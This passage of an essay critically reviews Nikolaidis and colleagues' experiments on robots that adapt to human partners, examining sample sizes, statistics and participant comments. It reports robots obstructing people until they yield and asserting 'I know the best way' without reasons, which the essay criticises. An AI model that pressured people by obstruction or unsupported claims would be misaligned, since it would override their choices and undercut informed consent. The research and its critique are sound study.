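One can object that a robot using BAM changes people's minds by obstructing them. It holds the table still until somebody yields, without explaining that its sensor needs to face the door. A person who gives in may have learned only that resisting takes longer. Some participants in the speech study saw the robot as an opponent, even though it could talk. One said it "wanted to be in control", and another wondered whether it was "programmed to oppose me".

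Nikolaidis and his co-authors give two answers. The first is that a person who keeps refusing gets their way. This safeguard works in the table task but is weaker with the robot arm, where it depends on the size of the penalty and how soon the robot recognises a refusal.

In the speech study, telling people which way to turn the table worked very well. Having the robot say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" did not significantly increase the share who switched, and many participants didn't believe it. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that robots should explain themselves selectively, especially when people can't check what they say. They contrast their result with earlier research on cars, in which drivers responded well to the message that there was an obstacle ahead. A driver can check that message by looking at the road, whereas the participants had no way to see whether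 the robot knew best.

In his thesis, Nikolaidis adds practical arguments against relying on speech. Factories are often too noisy for it, and pedestrians avoid each other without talking. Designers would have to write a phrase for each action, and people may overestimate the physical abilities of a robot that talks.

These are reasonable grounds for a robot not to talk all the time, but they don't show that giving reasons fails. A robot that says "I know the best way" asks the person to defer without telling them why. Nikolaidis recognises this and suggests that the robot could explain what its camera can and cannot see, but the study did not test this. The designers could also explain it before the task starts, which would avoid the problem of noise.

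The objection is stronger for some of the other uses he proposes, such as a home robot that can "nudge" its owner to take breaks and sleep more. The table-carrying robot has information about the doorway that its partner lacks, but much of the information relevant to how someone should spend their evening is about what that person wants.

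## What the experiments found

The main test of BAM compared three versions of HERB on the table task. Nikolaidis and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk and paid them 50 cents each. Participants said which way round they wanted to carry the table, then clicked a button at each step to turn it. If they and the robot tried to turn it in different directions, they saw a message saying so.

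The mutual-adaptation robot planned with BAM, while the fixed robot kept turning towards Goal A. The cross-training robot swapped roles with its partner once and then carried out the plan it had learned. Each participant worked with only one of the three.

The researchers excluded people who already preferred Goal A, since they had nothing to adapt to. They also excluded people who failed an attention check, left answers incomplete or gave the same answer to a statement and its opposite. That left 69 people, or 23 for each robot if the groups were equal.

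Participants counted as having adapted if they first preferred Goal B but finished the last trial at Goal A. 57% adapted to the mutual-adaptation robot, compared with 26% after cross-training (p = 0.036). Everyone who worked with the fixed robot had to end at A.

Participants also rated their agreement with the statement "HERB is trustworthy" on a five-point scale. They gave the mutual-adaptation robot higher ratings than the fixed one (p = 0.048). Their ratings of two statements about satisfaction and collaboration did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest this may be because participants interacted with the robot only briefly and through a screen.

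The researchers aimed to show that the ratings were no worse than those for cross-training. They used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a drop large enough to matter, here half a point. In the conference paper, all five ratings passed. After Nikolaidis and colleagues corrected for running several tests in the journal article, the ratings for trustworthiness, the robot's actions and the collaboration still passed, but those for the robot's intelligence and for satisfaction with its performance did not.

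### How strong the main result is

The difference between 57% and 26% is seven people, based on counts of 13 out of 23 and 6 out of 23, which reproduce the reported chi-square statistic of 4.39. Fisher's exact test, a common choice for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.07 on these counts. The chi-square test would also have given about 0.07 if one fewer person had adapted to the mutual-adaptation robot. The true gap could plausibly be anything from a few percentage points to more than 50.

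Some gap was also to be expected, because cross-training is designed to learn what people want and help them do it. The comparison therefore shows that a robot that resists changes more minds than one designed to go along, but not that the robot needed to estimate α. With the settings discussed earlier, a BAM robot gives way after one or two informative refusals, so a robot that pushed towards A three times and then gave up would have behaved in much the same way. The researchers did not test such a robot, and that is the comparison I would most like to see.

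Nikolaidis and his colleagues describe the result as an improvement in the team's effectiveness, but they merely assumed that Goal A was better, so the measure shows only how many people changed direction.

The trust result is even weaker. It rests on one questionnaire item with a p-value just under 0.05, reported alongside two satisfaction items that showed no difference. It would not be significant after correcting for the three comparisons.

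The researchers also checked whether less adaptable people in particular lost trust in the fixed robot. Among people who worked with it, those with higher estimated adaptability tended to trust it more (r = 0.45, p = 0.091), while the mutual-adaptation group showed no such pattern. These values imply a sample of only about 15 people, so the evidence is weak.

Participants' comments fit the researchers' account. One person who had resisted the fixed robot called it "stubborn", and a fifth of that group made negative remarks about its behaviour. In the mutual-adaptation group, 26% said the robot had tried to follow them. One said it "understood which way I wanted to go". Several people who gave in made up a reason for the robot's behaviour, such as "maybe the robot could not move backwards".

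### Carrying the table again

One encounter can't show whether a robot benefits later from giving way to a stubborn person. Nikolaidis and his co-authors hoped it would, because the person might trust the robot more and then be more willing to follow it the next time.

To test this, they had 43 people carry the table four times with the mutual-adaptation robot, in two parts of two trials each. Between the parts, they reset the robot's belief about α to uniform, so it again began by pushing towards Goal A.

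People were more likely to adapt in the first part if they trusted the robot more beforehand and had less confidence in their own ability to do the task. If the coefficients are effects per point on the rating scales, one more point of trust multiplied the odds of adapting by about 4.6, and one more point of self-confidence divided them by 5. Using the two ratings together classified 74% of people correctly, compared with 53% for guessing that nobody would adapt.

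Trust also rose among those who had insisted on Goal B, as the researchers had predicted, but only 13% of them (about three of 23) switched to Goal A in the second part. Everyone who had adapted in the first part stayed with Goal A, so the overall share choosing it rose from 47% to 53%, which was not a significant change.

The researchers think that people who had finished the task their own way expected the same moves to work again. Participants' ratings support this, since self-confidence rose among the holdouts too. If the researchers are right, giving way gains the person's trust but also reinforces their belief in the worse plan, a drawback that the robot's reward leaves out.

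Nobody in this experiment worked with a fixed robot, so part of the rise in trust could have come from familiarity, or from unusually low first ratings moving back towards the average.

### From the table to the hallway

In the hallway task, the person and the robot have to end up on opposite sides. The researchers asked each participant which side they preferred, then programmed the robot to prefer the same one. Neither side had any real advantage.

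A group of 65 people did only this task, and 48% of them switched sides. The robot's final estimate of α averaged 0.85 for those who switched and 0.07 for those who did not. Some difference was to be expected, because the robot calculated α from the same moves used to sort people into the two groups.

Another 58 people carried the table twice and then did the hallway task, with the robot's belief reset in between. Of those who had not adapted to the robot in the table task, 79% did not adapt in the hallway task either, and only half of those who had adapted did so again. The counts below are my reconstruction and fit the reported statistics.

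| Table task | Adapted in the hallway | Held out in the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted (34 people) | 17 | 17 |
| Held out (24 people) | 5 | 19 |

The link between the tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.021) but weak. Behaviour with the table explained 11.9% of the variance in behaviour in the hallway. The researchers report that their model classified 62.5% of people correctly, but on these counts, guessing that everyone would hold out would be about as accurate.

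The participants' explanations are more informative than the model. Many participants who held out in the table task had seen the robot give way and expected it to do so again. One wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Those who had adapted had never seen the robot yield, so they had less reason to expect it. Some of them held out in the hallway anyway, because they believed people should walk on the right.

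This is a problem for a constant α. A person who refuses because they know the robot will give in may be quite flexible, but the robot records the refusal as low adaptability. After the table task, about 38% of people adapted in the hallway, compared with 48% of those who did only the hallway task. The difference is consistent with people having learned that the robot yields, but chance could easily explain a difference of this size.

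Treating α as constant seems reasonable within one short task. Over several tasks, it makes the robot plan wrongly, as though giving way now will not affect how its partner behaves later. In his thesis, Nikolaidis suggests that people become less adaptable as they come to see the robot as more adaptable, but he leaves testing this for future work.

Mun and colleagues use a similar idea in their merging car. They separate the other driver's strategy, which changes quickly, from the driver's belief about the car, which changes slowly and shapes the strategy. A robot that carried tables with the same person every day would need a similar model, because once the person learned that it yields after three refusals, they could refuse three times to get Goal B.

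### Letting the robot speak

In the speech study, Nikolaidis and colleagues tested whether words would work better than pushing. They used the same online table task with 151 people and three robots, all of which could still push. One robot was silent, another could also give the command "Let's rotate the table clockwise", and the third could say "I think I know the best way of doing the task". The researchers call this last statement a state-conveying action because it gives the person information about the robot's reasoning.

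For the command, they added compliance, c, to the model as a second hidden number. When a person disagrees with the robot, the chance that they switch is

- α if the robot's last action was a turn of the table
- c if its last action was a command.

Both numbers can take the same five values, so the robot's belief covers 25 combinations. The robot can now allow for someone who resists a push but may still accept a command. In one simulated run, the robot pushed, the person resisted, and the robot then gave the command. It gave way only when the person ignored the command too.

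The sentence about knowing the best way doesn't name a direction, so the researchers modelled it as something that can change α. To estimate the change, they had people do one silent round, then a second in which the robot began by saying the sentence and aimed for the opposite of the goal they had just reached. People whose α had been 0.5 or more became fully adaptable, while some of those with a low α did not change. The researchers did not run a second silent round for comparison, so they could not separate the effect of the sentence from that of repeating the task.

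Nikolaidis and his colleagues learned the starting belief about c from data, as they had for α, using how often each person switched after a command. Most people obeyed the first command, so the robot started out expecting commands to work better than pushes.

In the main experiment, 60% of people adapted to the silent robot, 79% to the one that said it thought it knew the best way, and 100% to the one that could give commands. The robot that could give commands had a significantly higher adaptation rate than both others. The difference between 79% and 60% was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with about 50 people in each group, a gap of that size gives an uncorrected p-value of about 0.04, so the experiment does not show that the robot's statement had no effect.

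The researchers wondered whether "I think" had made the robot sound unsure. In a follow-up with 52 people, the robot said "I know the best way of doing the task", and 90% adapted. This was not significantly more than the 79% who adapted when it said "I think", but it was well above the 60% for the silent robot, although the researchers recruited those last two groups separately. The assertion probably changed some people's behaviour, even though many of them did not believe it.

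Trust ratings for the command robot and the silent robot were equivalent to within half a point. The researchers could not establish the same for the robot that said it thought it knew best, and they conclude that it failed to retain people's trust. The test does not support that conclusion, because failing to show that two ratings are equivalent does not show that one is lower. Some comments do suggest a loss of trust. One participant in the follow-up wrote that "the robot was wrong, which made me not trust it".

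The 100% figure includes people who switched after a single push and never heard the command. The rest were doing a short paid task, had no stake in the table's direction, and found it easy to follow an instruction. Someone with years of experience moving furniture might be less willing to comply. Still, a few participants worked out a reason for themselves, and one guessed correctly that the robot "wanted to see the doorway".

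### Repeats and physical robots

The later experiments partly repeat the original one. With a silent mutual-adaptation robot, 47% of people adapted in the first part of the four-trial experiment, about 59% in the table task of the transfer study and 60% in the speech study. The original figure of 57% falls within this range. The best-supported finding of the series is that roughly half of people will follow such a robot in the online table task.

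Much less evidence supports the comparisons with other robots. None of the later table experiments included a cross-training robot or a fixed one, so for this task the claims about adaptation and trust depend on the original 69 participants. The closest test with a physical robot is the joystick study by Nikolaidis and colleagues. It supports the claim that a robot that resists people changes their minds, but people in that task could not block the robot.

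These studies are fairly large for the field. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, reviewed 77 reports on people and machines that adapt to each other, several of which had ten participants or fewer. They list 69 participants for the 2016 BAM paper and 170 for the 2017 article. The 170 includes the original 69, the 43 who repeated the table task and the 58 in the transfer study, but not the 65 who did only the hallway task.

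A larger online sample would still not settle how people behave with a real table. On a screen, refusing takes one click. With a real table, the person would feel a heavy machine pushing back through the tabletop, which might make them give in sooner or resent it more. Mun and colleagues did test repeated influence with real vehicles, over ten successive merges. Their car consistently got the human driver to yield, but it used a different model of the driver, and yielding only required the driver to slow down.
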